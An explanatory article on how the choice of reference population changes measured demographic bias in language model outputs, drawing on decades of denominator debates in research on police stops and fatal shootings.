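# Choosing Reference Populations When Measuring Demographic Bias in Language Model Outputs

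## What it means to compare model outputs with a reference population

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing called its training data. People ask these models for short stories, profiles of imaginary customers, and practice cases for teaching medical students. These texts need a person in them, and when the request doesn't specify the person's gender or race, the model often does. Someone can ask for a story about a nurse a thousand times and count how many of the nurses are women.

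Researchers who study demographic bias in language models count how often each group appears in a large set of outputs, then compare that count with a reference. The reference may be an equal split between groups, the share of women among working nurses, the share of each race among people who have a disease (for a medical case), or how often each group appears in the training data. Any claim that a model "over-represents" women depends on such a reference. The evaluator has to choose it, and different choices can make the same outputs look biased in opposite directions.

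### When the model supplies the group

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) followed the usual procedure. They asked four models for profiles of people in 41 occupations in the United States. Each profile had seven fields, including gender and ethnicity, and the prompt didn't suggest a value for either. Three of the models wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and the fourth, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote 1,000. Evaluators can count the values in these fields directly. In a story, they have to infer gender from pronouns or descriptions, and some stories don't indicate it.

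The result is an output share, which is the percentage of outputs about a given group among those where the character's group is identifiable. Because this excludes outputs with no identifiable group, it makes sense to report their number separately, as Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) do in *Who Should Be Generated?*. If 200 of 1,000 stories leave gender open and 320 are about women, the output share of women is 320 out of 800, or 40%. A second model that left gender open in 800 of 1,000 stories and wrote 80 about women would also have a share of 40%, despite writing far fewer stories about women.

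In such a test, only the pattern across many outputs can be criticised. An invented chief executive has no true gender, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so no single output is an error.

When prompts state the group, evaluators can compare the model's outputs for one group with its outputs for another. In *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 pairs of loan applicant descriptions from a German credit dataset. Each pair had the same credit history, loan amount and job, but a different gender. The model had to judge whether each applicant was likely to have a good credit rating, and it was correct for 78% of the men and 44% of the women. Interpreting that difference doesn't require knowing how many women apply for loans, because the comparison is with the men in the same pairs. The evaluators chose how many men and women to include,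 and the model only judged their credit.

Most of the older formal definitions of fairness fit the loan test. They apply to real people whose groups are known, and they count a decision as fair if it treats those groups alike. Zheng and colleagues reviewed thirteen such criteria and found none that provides a reference for invented characters, who have no group until the model assigns one.

Some studies fall in between. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the start of a sentence about a man or woman of a stated ethnicity and let it fill in the job. Each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity got 7,000 prompts, so each made up an eighth of the imaginary workforce. To compare the results with US labour statistics, the researchers had to rescale each combination to its actual share of workers. An output share describes the model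 only when the model assigned the attribute being counted. Here the researchers assigned gender, so sending twice as many prompts about women would have raised the raw share of women in most jobs without any change in the model.

### Gap, ratio and distance

The people or texts on the other side of the comparison are the reference population. The percentage that each group makes up there is the reference distribution, or reference for short. A uniform reference gives every group the same share and needs no actual population behind it. Two formulas then compare the shares of a single group:

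gap = output share − reference share (in percentage points)

ratio = output share ÷ reference share

Van der Linden and colleagues used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures as their reference, in which women are 20% of software developers. In the outputs of Google's Gemini 2.5, women were 85% of software developers. The model's share is 65 percentage points higher than the reference share, or 4.25 times as large.

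Which group fares worse can depend on whether the comparison uses the gap or the ratio. Averaged over occupations and models, the same audit found White workers 31 points below their share in the labour data and Black workers 9 points below. The gap is larger for White workers, but as van der Linden and colleagues note, 9 points is a much larger part of Black workers' original share. In an invented workforce that is 75% White and 12% Black, subtracting 31 and 9 points leaves 44% and 3%, which gives ratios of 0.59 and 0.25. The ratio can make a small difference look large when the reference share is tiny. A group that goes from 1% to 3% has tripled, but the difference is only two characters in a hundred. It is safer to report both measures.

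With five or ten groups the list of gaps gets long, and evaluators often want one number. The usual choice is total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute gaps:

TVD = ½ × (|gap₁| + |gap₂| + … + |gapₖ|)

Here k is the number of groups and the gaps are fractions, so 10 points is 0.10. The formula halves the sum because every point one group gains is a point another group loses, and the sum counts both. The result is the fraction of outputs that would have to change group for the whole set to match the reference. With two groups, it is the size of either group's gap.

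*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses this distance to compare counts of male and female words with a uniform reference. Doan and colleagues repeated the calculation for Meta's Llama 2, which produced 3,257 male words and 2,464 female ones. Male words made up 56.9% of the total, so the distance from an even split is about 0.069.

Swapping the two counts leaves the distance at 0.069, because the absolute value discards the sign. The score would be the same if one version of a model favoured men and the next favoured women by the same amount. Anyone who reports a distance therefore has to report the signed gaps as well.

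The largest possible distance from a uniform reference is 1 − 1/k for k groups, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides by that maximum so that scores range from 0 to 1 for any number of groups. This divisor is right only for a uniform reference. Against a workforce with 20% women, a model that wrote only women would have a distance of 0.8, above the two-group maximum of 0.5. The formula also assumes that the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone, in which case the gaps add up to zero. The racial gaps in the persona audit (−31, −9, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers) add up to −11. In the labour data, a worker can be counted in more than one group, while the models almost never assigned a character to two.

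These numbers alone do not establish bias. A disparity is any difference between groups, whatever its cause. Bias is a disparity that somebody judges wrong by a stated standard, which may be accuracy, equal shares or equal treatment. Authors make this judgement at different points. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as deviation from a desired distribution, equal or real-world depending on the application, so they make the judgement when they call a distribution desired. Van der Linden and colleagues treat their labour figures as "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". The same workforce figures can serve as a descriptive reference, which records how things are, or a normative one, which sets out how the outputs ought to be. Zheng and colleagues reserve the word "target" for the normative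 use, and they want the evaluator to argue for the target rather than adopt it along with the data.

### One set of stories, three gaps

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 stories about software developers and that 400 of the developers are women. Suppose also that women make up 20% of real software developers and 30% of the developers in the model's training text.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap | Ratio | Distance |
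|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −10 points | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Workforce | 20% | +20 points | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Training text | 30% | +10 points | 1.33 | 0.10 |

The model under-represents women relative to the reference in the first row and over-represents them relative to the other two. Its distance from equal shares and from the training text is the same, 0.10, although one comparison shows under-representation and the other shows over-representation.

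Generating more stories makes the estimate of the output share more precise, but it doesn't show which reference population to use. With 1,000 stories, the margin of error on the 40% is about 3 percentage points either way. With 100,000 stories, it is about 0.3 points. The evaluator can then measure each gap more precisely, but the gap is still −10 points against the 50% reference, +20 against the 20% reference, and +10 against the 30% reference.

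Zheng and colleagues compared 51,840 real outputs from six models with two reference populations. They scored race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance that runs from 0 to 1. The first reference was the resident population of the place in the prompt. Chance alone would give a perfectly matching model a score of at most about 0.03, but the lowest score among the six was 0.508, so sampling error could not explain the mismatch. When they replaced this reference with equal shares for each group and kept the same outputs, scores for individual combinations of place, role and prompt format rose or fell by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

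The choice of reference changes the direction of a gap only when the output share lies between two candidate references, as 40% lies between 30% and 50%. In another test, Zheng and colleagues asked each of the six models 30 times for a chief executive in the United States, and women made up between 77% and 100% of each model's results. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would be 50%. Even the lowest model's share is above these references, by 44, 27.2 and 27 points respectively. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a result in which 8% of software developers were women, which is below both the 21% in its US workforce figures and an equal split. In such cases the choice of reference still affects the size of the gap, and someone still has to decide whether the gap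 is a fault.

The choice of reference population can also determine whether there is a gap at all. Shrestha and Srinivasan tested models that write text one word at a time, the type behind today's chatbots, for bias in how they link gender and profession. They found no bias when the desired distribution was an equal gender split, but notable bias when it was the real-world split. A model that splits every profession evenly by gender will get both results wherever the real profession is lopsided.

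Which of the three gaps in the invented example counts as bias depends on the question being asked, and nobody can choose that question from the stories alone. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) chooses equal over proportional representation because it gives every group the same opportunity and counteracts stereotypes. By that standard, the bias is −10 and the model should write more women. A company that wants its invented developers to resemble the people who do the job would measure the bias as +20 and want fewer women. A researcher who wants to know what the model did with the pattern in its training text would use the +10 gap, and might not call it bias at all.

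Research on police stops has faced the same problem for decades. A police department can count the drivers its officers stopped, by race, but it has no matching count of the population at risk, which is everyone on those roads at those hours who was driving in a way that might draw an officer's attention. *Searching for the Denominator* (2001), an early paper on stop data from San Jose, argues that neither resident population nor crime figures are an adequate substitute. *Methods for Assessing Racially Biased Policing* (2010) reviews many other candidates, from drivers' licence records to red-light cameras. In *Measuring Racial Disparities in Police Stops*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) estimate the driving population from mobile GPS data, but still write of a "Missing Denominator". Policing researchers call the reference a "benchmark", which in AI research means a test dataset, and one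 of their standard measures, the disproportionality index, is the ratio defined above. The parallel is limited because there is a true number of drivers on a road, however hard it is to find, whereas a model's invented developers were not drawn from any real population, and the evaluator has several known numbers with no agreement on which one applies. Still, policing researchers have had twenty-five years to try different denominators on the same kind of data, and in *Understanding Disparities in Policing Outcomes*, Cherkauskas, Engel and Corsaro (2026) conclude that the findings vary dramatically with the denominator a researcher picks.

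## How the choice of denominator changed the findings on police stops and shootings

In 2006, New York City police recorded 506,491 stops of pedestrians suspected of a crime. Black people made up 53% of those stopped. The police department asked RAND, a research organisation, whether the stop records indicated racial bias. RAND's *Analysis of Racial Disparities in the New York City Police Department's Stop...* (2007) compared the stops with three reference populations: the city's residents, people arrested in the previous year, and suspects described by victims of violent crime.

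| Reference | Stops of Black pedestrians | Stops of Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50% more than expected | As expected |
| People arrested in 2005 | About as expected (1% fewer) | 6% more |
| Suspects in violent crimes | 20 to 30% fewer | 5 to 10% more |

Depending on the reference population, Black pedestrians appear either heavily over-represented or heavily under-represented among those stopped. The result for Hispanic pedestrians hardly changes, because the choice of reference population matters little for a group whose share is similar in all of them.

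The 50% figure is already adjusted for precinct. Black people made up 53% of stops and 24% of residents, a simple ratio of 2.2. RAND then compared stops with residents inside each precinct and averaged the results, which lowered the ratio to 1.5. Many of the precincts with the most officers also have large nonwhite populations, so citywide totals can show a larger disparity than the precincts do (an instance of Simpson's paradox).

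### RAND's objections to its own references

RAND calls the census the most widely used reference and the least reliable. Comparing stops with the resident population measures bias only if all residents are equally likely to meet an officer and to do something that looks suspicious. But officers patrol some areas far more than others, many people on a given street live elsewhere, and rates of offending may differ between groups.

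Arrest records better represent the people officers might suspect, but officers produce those records. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and White residents who commit equal numbers of offences, but officers are twice as likely to stop a Black resident and twice as likely to arrest one. Black people then make up two-thirds of stops and two-thirds of arrests. The same bias raises both shares, so their ratio is 1 and the comparison shows no bias. RAND warns that an arrest reference "may actually hide bias if it exists".

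The findings also depend on which type of arrest is the benchmark. RAND found no clear racial difference when it compared stops for suspected violent crime with arrests for violent crime, or drug stops with drug arrests. But officers stopped Black pedestrians for suspected weapon possession 8% more often than expected from weapon arrests. The records list each arrest under its most serious charge, so arresting a robber who has a gun counts as a robbery arrest. If weapon offenses are recorded under other charges more often for Black suspects, that could explain the 8% difference.

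In *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?*, Ridgeway (2008) considers suspect descriptions a more promising reference because they come from victims and don't depend on what officers decide. But the reference works only if suspects of every race are equally visible to the police. RAND gives the example of a precinct where 40 Black people and 40 White people match suspect descriptions, and an unbiased officer stops every match he sees. If 20 of the White suspects stay indoors or travel by car, the officer stops 40 Black suspects and 20 White ones. Black people are then 67% of his stops but 50% of the suspects, although he treated everyone alike.

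Starr (2015), in *Explaining Race Gaps in Policing*, objects specifically to using violent crime as the reference. RAND compared the Black share of all stops (53%) with the Black share of violent-crime suspect descriptions (69%), but officers made most stops for other reasons, such as suspected trespassing or drug possession. Racial differences in offending are larger for violent crime than for most other crime, so a violent-crime reference exaggerates how much of the disparity offending can explain. RAND also ran the comparison using only stops where the officer had noted a match with a suspect description, and got the same result. That answers part of Starr's objection but leaves the problem of visibility unresolved.

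These warnings had little effect on how people used the numbers. The New York Sun's *Study Finds No Pattern of Racial Profiling* reported that police officials had hailed the study, and quoted the finding that police stopped Black pedestrians 20 to 30% less often than predicted from suspect descriptions. RAND later published answers to questions alongside the report, in which it said that people should not rely on any of the three references to decide whether the stops were race-neutral. One aim of the study had been to demonstrate how badly such references work.

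### Comparing officers with their colleagues

RAND instead compared each officer's stops with stops that other officers made in similar circumstances. It matched them on the month, day and time, the precise location, the officer's assignment, whether the officer wore a uniform, and whether a radio call had prompted the stop. One Brooklyn officer made 392 stops, and 83% were of Black pedestrians. That is 59 points above the Black share of city residents (24%), but 5 points above the Black share of pedestrians in the matched stops by colleagues (78%).

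RAND could do this for 2,756 officers, who had made 54% of all the stops. It flagged five for stopping far more Black pedestrians than their colleagues did and ten for stopping far more Hispanic pedestrians. *Methods for Racial Profiling Analysis* (Ridgeway, 2008) lists the five. Black pedestrians made up 64% of one officer's stops, against 20% for colleagues in similar circumstances. The paper explains that with thousands of officers, many will differ from their colleagues by chance, so the usual statistical cutoff would have flagged 242, nearly all of them probably false alarms.

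This method controls for time and place without requiring an estimate of who was on the street. But RAND acknowledges that it will flag nobody if all the officers in a precinct are equally biased, because none of them will differ from the others. It therefore can't establish that the typical officer is fair. Of another 15,855 officers, most had made too few stops for RAND to analyse.

### Seven denominators for the same shootings

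The spread is wider still in research on fatal shootings. Police in the United States shot and killed between 963 and 995 people a year from 2015 to 2017, according to a count by *The Washington Post*. Tregle, Nix and Alpert (2018), in *Disparity Does Not Mean Bias*, compared the Black and White deaths in that count with seven references, using this formula:

Black-to-White ratio = (Black people shot ÷ Black people in the reference) ÷ (White people shot ÷ White people in the reference)

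In 2015, police killed 259 Black people and 497 White people. That was 6.5 Black people and 2.1 White people per million residents of each group, a Black-to-White ratio of 3.04. Per thousand arrests for weapons offences in each group, it was 5.8 Black people and 7.8 White people, a ratio of 0.75.

| Reference | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.04 | 2.92 | 2.77 |
| All police-initiated contacts | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.19 |
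| Traffic stops | 3.65 | 3.51 | 3.41 |
| Street stops | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| All arrests | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| Arrests for violent crime | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Arrests for weapons offences | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Each column uses the same deaths throughout, so only the racial mix of the denominator changes the ratio. In 2015 police killed 1.92 White people for every Black person they killed, so the ratio drops below 1 whenever the reference group has fewer than 1.92 White people for every Black person. There are 5.84 White people for every Black person in the population, 2.62 in all arrests, and 1.44 in weapons arrests.

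The newspaper couldn't determine the race of everyone who died, and the number of people whose race was unknown rose from 29 in 2015 to 83 in 2017. Tregle and colleagues therefore recalculated each ratio, first counting all of these people as White and then as Black. For violent-crime arrests in 2017, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04, so even the direction of the disparity is uncertain.

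Each reference in the table tends to be closer than the one above it to the situations in which police shoot people. Most residents have no contact with an officer in a given year, and most people who do have contact are drivers in traffic stops that end peacefully. Arrests for violent crimes are more dangerous, but using them as the reference requires three assumptions, which Tregle and colleagues state explicitly: officers shoot in response to behaviour that looks imminently dangerous, criminal behaviour is a reasonable proxy for such danger, and arrests are a reasonable proxy for criminal behaviour.

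All three can fail. Many fatal shootings begin with a traffic stop, a domestic dispute or a call about someone who is mentally ill, and have nothing to do with violent crime. The arrest figures come from departments that cover only about four-fifths of the population, and small departments, which account for many of the deaths, are the most likely to be missing. Officers also decide whom to stop, search and arrest. If they arrest Black people on weaker grounds, the number of Black arrests rises and the ratio falls.

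Tregle and colleagues describe two studies that narrowed the denominator further, to people at whom an officer pointed a gun. In Dallas, race did not predict which of these people the police shot, and in an unnamed southwestern department, officers were less likely to shoot if the person was Black. This denominator excludes almost everyone who was never in danger of being shot, but it also takes earlier police decisions as given, including the decision to point a gun. Officers in the southwestern department had pointed guns at four times as many Black people as White people, and judging whether that figure is reasonable requires another reference population.

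### The case for dividing by crime, and why it overcorrects

Cesario, Johnson and Terrill (2019), in *Is There Evidence of Racial Disparity in Police Use of Deadly Force?*, argue for denominators based on crime. Police use deadly force mainly in certain situations, most of which involve a crime. If members of one group are in those situations more often, police will shoot a larger share of that group even if officers treat everyone alike. The denominator should therefore be the number of people from each group in such situations. Cesario and colleagues estimated this number with 16 measures of crime and found no systematic evidence of a disparity against Black people in the fatal police shootings of 2015 and 2016.

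The argument about exposure is a good reason to reject population as the reference. But Starr had already shown, for police stops, that dividing by crime instead gives the wrong answer whenever police also stop people who have committed no crime.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 100 offenders in Group A and 50 in Group B. In both groups, police stop 50% of offenders and 5% of everyone else.

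| | Group A | Group B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Offenders | 100 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Stops of offenders | 50 | 25 | 2.00 |
| Stops of other people | 45 | 47.5 | 0.95 |
| All stops | 95 | 72.5 | 1.31 |

Police are equally likely to stop two people who behave the same way, whichever group they belong to. Group A has twice as many offenders as the other group but only 1.31 times as many stops. Dividing 1.31 by 2 gives 0.66, which wrongly suggests that police are lenient towards Group A. If the reference is the population instead, the result is 1.31, and police wrongly appear harsh towards Group A. The stop ratio is lower than the offender ratio because police also stop people who are not offenders, and those stops roughly follow the population, which pulls the total towards an even split.

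The same arithmetic can hide real bias. Suppose that police are more lenient with Group B and stop 33% of its offenders and 3.3% of everyone else in it. A person in Group A is then one and a half times as likely to be stopped as a person in Group B who has done the same thing. Group B now has about 48 stops and Group A still has 95, a ratio of 1.99. Because this almost equals the crime ratio of 2, the evaluator wrongly reports that crime explains the whole disparity.

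Dividing by crime gives the right answer if police stop only offenders, or if both groups offend at the same rate. Otherwise, the error grows with the share of stopped people who are innocent and with the difference between the groups' offending rates. In New York, only 49,328 of the 506,491 stops led to an arrest or a summons. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, replied to the study in *Rand Report Glosses Over Racial Disparities in NYPD's Stop-and-Frisk Practices*, which says about 90% of the people stopped had done nothing unlawful. That claim is slightly too strong, because some of them may have committed offences that the officer couldn't prove. Still, the share of innocent people was probably well above the 55% in the invented example, so RAND's comparison with suspect descriptions is open to Starr's objection. In 2013 a federal court rejected comparisons with crime shares in *Floyd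 v. City of New York*, a lawsuit over the stops, because almost everyone police had stopped was innocent.

Starr proposes comparing offenders with offenders and non-offenders with non-offenders. In the first version of the example, this gives 50% for offenders in both groups and 5% for non-offenders in both groups, which correctly shows equal treatment. The comparison requires data on the conduct of people whom police did not stop, but police records don't contain it. Starr points to surveys that ask respondents about both their own offences and their contact with the police, but only a few exist.

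### The wrong denominator for unarmed people

Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Police Use of Deadly Force Against Unarmed Individuals Persist*, applied similar reasoning directly to the shooting data. In their model, a share *c* of each group are armed offenders and the rest are unarmed and have committed no crime. Police kill an armed offender with probability *f* and an unarmed non-offender with probability *u*. The expected number of deaths per member of the group is:

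deaths per person = c × f + (1 − c) × u

Cesario and colleagues divide deaths by the number of offenders instead of the number of people, which amounts to dividing this expression by *c*:

deaths per offender = f + u × (1 − c) ÷ c

An evaluator would want to compare the first term, *f*, between groups. The second term comes from deaths of people who were not offenders, and for the same *u* it is larger in the group with less crime. It is zero only if police never kill unarmed non-offenders, or if everyone in the group is an offender.

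Ross and colleagues therefore separate the deaths by whether the person killed was armed. Offenders are the right denominator for armed people, and the method of Cesario and colleagues works for them, but the right denominator for unarmed people is non-offenders. If violent-crime rates are those in a 2016 national survey of crime victims, dividing unarmed deaths by offenders multiplies the true Black-to-White ratio of death rates by about 0.38. If police were 2.6 times as likely to kill an unarmed Black non-offender as an unarmed White one, the calculation would give 2.6 × 0.38, or about 1, and an evaluator would report no disparity.

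The two teams agree about armed suspects. Ross and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 and 2016 deaths with the survey data and found that police had killed armed Black and White people roughly in proportion to each group's rate of violent crime. For unarmed people, they found a clear disparity against Black people with every measure of crime they tried.

Ross and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that everyone armed when police killed them came from the offending population and everyone unarmed came from the rest. They accept that this is unlikely to hold exactly. If some of the unarmed people were committing violent crimes, the denominator for unarmed killings should include some offenders too, and the disparity could be smaller than they report. The disparity remained when they used Cesario and colleagues' own coding to analyse only people who were unarmed and not attacking anyone.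 For that group, the number of violent offenders is a poor measure of who was at risk, and Ross and colleagues' argument is stronger.

The source of the crime data also affects the results. The incident records that police departments submit to a national database show larger racial differences in violent crime than the survey of victims does. With the police records, armed White people appear to die more often than their crime rate predicts. Ross and colleagues trust the survey more because it samples households at random and doesn't depend on where officers patrol or what they choose to report.

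### Measuring exposure, or avoiding the need to

Researchers who study traffic stops have tried to count the people at risk directly. Tregle and colleagues describe several methods, including posting observers at busy intersections and using records of two-car collisions, because the driver not at fault is close to a random draw from everyone on the road. Starr recounts a 1994 study of the New Jersey Turnpike in which researchers drove just above the speed limit and noted the race of the drivers who overtook them. Black drivers were 15% of these speeders and 35% of drivers stopped by police.

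Even a direct count of speeders depends on how speeding is defined. Starr also quotes a defender of the police who uses a stricter definition, driving at least 80 miles per hour in a 65 zone. Black drivers were 25% of that group and 23% of stops. The two comparisons use different stop figures, so the definition of speeding doesn't explain the whole reversal. But an officer is unlikely to stop a driver who is two miles per hour over the limit, and counting such drivers puts many people back in the denominator who had little risk of being stopped.

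Location data from phones make it possible to compare drivers at the same speed. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. The researchers calculated speed from the distance between phone locations recorded every ten seconds, and matched 19.4 million of these location records with records of speeding tickets. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely than White drivers to get a ticket, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines.

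This design avoids two of the problems with police records by including drivers whom no officer stopped and by measuring speed without relying on what an officer wrote down. The choice of denominator still affects the apparent size of the disparity. In about 85% of the location reports, the driver was not speeding, so no officer could properly have written a ticket. Averaged over every report, the largest estimated difference is roughly one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving. The difference is much larger among the roughly 3% of reports in which drivers were well over the limit.

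Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the disparity to animus against minorities, because differences in accidents and repeat offences do not explain it. That conclusion about motive is less certain than the disparity itself, since officers may react to things the data don't record. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre in Chicago, also cautions that the results may not apply to other drivers or states.

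In 2006, Grogger and Ridgeway developed a test for bias in police stops that doesn't require knowing the racial makeup of drivers on the road. Officers can see a driver's race more easily in daylight than in the dark, so if race influences whom they stop, the Black share of stops should be higher in daylight. The test compares stops at the same time of the evening in different seasons, because different people drive at different times of day. At 6:30 p.m., for example, it is light in June and dark in December.

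The test uses odds, which are the number of stops of Black drivers divided by the number of stops of other drivers:

K = odds in daylight ÷ odds in darkness

Suppose that Black drivers are 40% of stops at half past six in the season when it is light and 35% in the season when it is dark. The odds are 0.67 and 0.54, and their ratio, K, is 1.24, which suggests that officers stop more Black drivers when they can see them. The share of Black drivers on the road cancels out of this calculation if it is the same at half past six in both seasons. Ridgeway reports a K of 0.99 for 18,082 stops in Cincinnati from 2003 to 2006, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.06. This gives no sign that seeing a driver's race affected whom the officers stopped.

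The test is reliable only if the mix of drivers at a given hour doesn't change with the season and officers are equally likely to record stops in the light and in the dark. Streetlights weaken the test because they may let officers see who is driving after dark. The test also can't detect bias that doesn't depend on seeing the driver, such as a decision to send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods at every hour.

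### Applying this to model outputs

A descriptive reference population should include only people to whom the counted event could have happened. When a model invents a character, the prompt largely determines who those people are. A request for a story about a software developer can only produce a developer, so an evaluator checking whether the model reflects the real world should leave out residents who do other jobs. Similarly, a study of speeding tickets should leave out people who weren't speeding. This rule doesn't apply to an equal-shares standard.

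Prompts that allow several kinds of character can reproduce the problem that Starr found. Suppose an evaluator asks for 1,000 stories set in a hospital, and the main character is a nurse in 500 and a patient in the other 500. Suppose also that women are 90% of real nurses and 50% of real patients, and that the model matches both figures exactly. Women are then the main characters in 450 nurse stories and 250 patient stories, or 70% of the total. That is 20 points below their share of real nurses and 20 points above their share of real patients. Comparing the nurse stories only with real nurses, and the patient stories only with real patients, gives a gap of zero for each.

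Evaluators should also distrust a reference that the process being tested helped produce. Arrest records have this fault when the question is whether the police are biased. An audit of a language model has the same fault if the evaluator takes the reference percentage of women among nurses from the model's own answers or from web pages it wrote.

Comparing a model with other models carries the same risk as comparing an officer with colleagues. In the test of US chief executives described earlier, all six models made most of the executives women. Comparing each model with the other five could identify an outlier, but it would miss this shared tendency. Labour statistics don't have this problem because they don't depend on the models' outputs.

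## Deciding which question the comparison should answer

Labour statistics are a good reference for some questions about a language model and useless for others. Most research on demographic bias in these models addresses one of five questions, and each needs a different comparison.

| Question | Compare the outputs with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model describe a population accurately? | Official statistics | Are 20% of its software developers women, as in the workforce? |
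| Does it meet a chosen target? | Equal shares or another stated goal | Are half of its developers women? |
| Does it exaggerate its training data? | Shares in the training text | If 30% of developers in the training text are women, does the model write even fewer? |
| Does it treat like cases alike? | Its answer to a prompt that differs only in the group | Does the same CV get the same rating for a man and a woman? |
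| Does it hold groups to different standards? | How its decisions turn out for each group | Do the women it recommends for jobs perform better than the men? |

The earlier 1,000 invented stories about software developers are enough to answer the first three questions, but they don't show how the model would rate a real woman's CV.

A study can use two references if it has two questions. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares generated faces with world population figures and with faces the same model produces when the prompt mentions no emotion. The first comparison shows how far the generated faces are from the world's demographics, and the second isolates what changes when the prompt asks for an emotion.

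### Scoring the same models on accuracy and on equal shares

In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) scored ten models on both standards, using official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States on the gender split in each occupation. The models were of an older type that fills in a missing word. The researchers wrote sentences like "The sister works as a carpenter", hid the gendered word, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of 28 gendered words in the gap. They averaged these probabilities to get the model's gender split for each occupation.

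The normative score is the percentage of the model's predictions that fall between 45% and 55% for either gender. The descriptive score is the percentage that put an occupation in the same category as the official figures: mostly women (over 55%), mostly men, or balanced. The paper calls both "bias scores", but a higher score means closer agreement.

| Model and country | Normative | Descriptive | From mostly female jobs | From mostly male jobs | From balanced jobs |
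|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, US | 12.5 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, UK | 0.0 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NB-BERT, Norway | 18.6 | 36.5 | 23.7 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| CamemBERT, France | 10.5 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 |

The models' descriptive scores of 34.1 to 48.9% are weak evidence that they describe the world better than they meet the ideal, even though their normative scores were only 0 to 18.6%. RoBERTa-large classified no UK occupation as balanced and got no mostly male occupation right, so it must have linked every mostly male occupation with women. It probably got a descriptive score of 34.6% only because about a third of the occupations on the UK list are mostly female.

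The categories are also coarse, since an occupation with 56% women counts the same as one with 98%. No model can do well on both scores unless most occupations are balanced in reality, because a model that matched the official figures perfectly would have a normative score equal to the share of occupations that are balanced.

### When the right answer depends on the group

In the United States, the military draft has applied only to men. A model that answers as if it applied to both men and women is wrong, even though it treats the two groups alike. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward a model for ignoring such differences.

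They also sorted the benchmarks by what the questions require. Descriptive questions have a factual answer, while normative questions require a value judgement, such as who should get a loan. A third type, which they call correlation, leaves open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the benchmarks were of this type, and only three of the 37 both made their purpose clear and required a model to distinguish between groups.

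Requests for stories about an unspecified character belong to the correlation type. The model's answer doesn't show which standard applies, because it may mix a statistical standard with an ideal one. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal value.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of their own, with 2,000 questions each. The four descriptive ones cover religion, occupations, discrimination law and asylum claims. The four normative ones cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In half of the questions the groups should be distinguished, and in the other half they should not. Two scores summarise the answers:

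difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that treats all groups alike scores zero on difference awareness, however well it does on older tests.

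In late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. Some models correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but answered "neither" when the prompt asked them to be fair.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only the normative half of this suite. They left out the descriptive questions because a wrong answer could mean either that the model ignores group differences or that it doesn't know the facts. They had the model decide whether the situation calls for treating groups differently before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, so they argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default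 to equal treatment.

Leaving out the descriptive half only partly solves the problem. One of the remaining normative questions is whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black Americans as college teachers. The benchmark's answer is yes because Black Americans are under-represented in that job, according to labour statistics. A model that doesn't know this can still get the question wrong.

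### Asking the same model to predict and to recommend

Wang and colleagues used different questions for facts and for values. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cases for both. Its Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark has 697 pairs of candidates with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a disadvantaged group. Models get one prompt about who is likely to be chosen and another about who should be.

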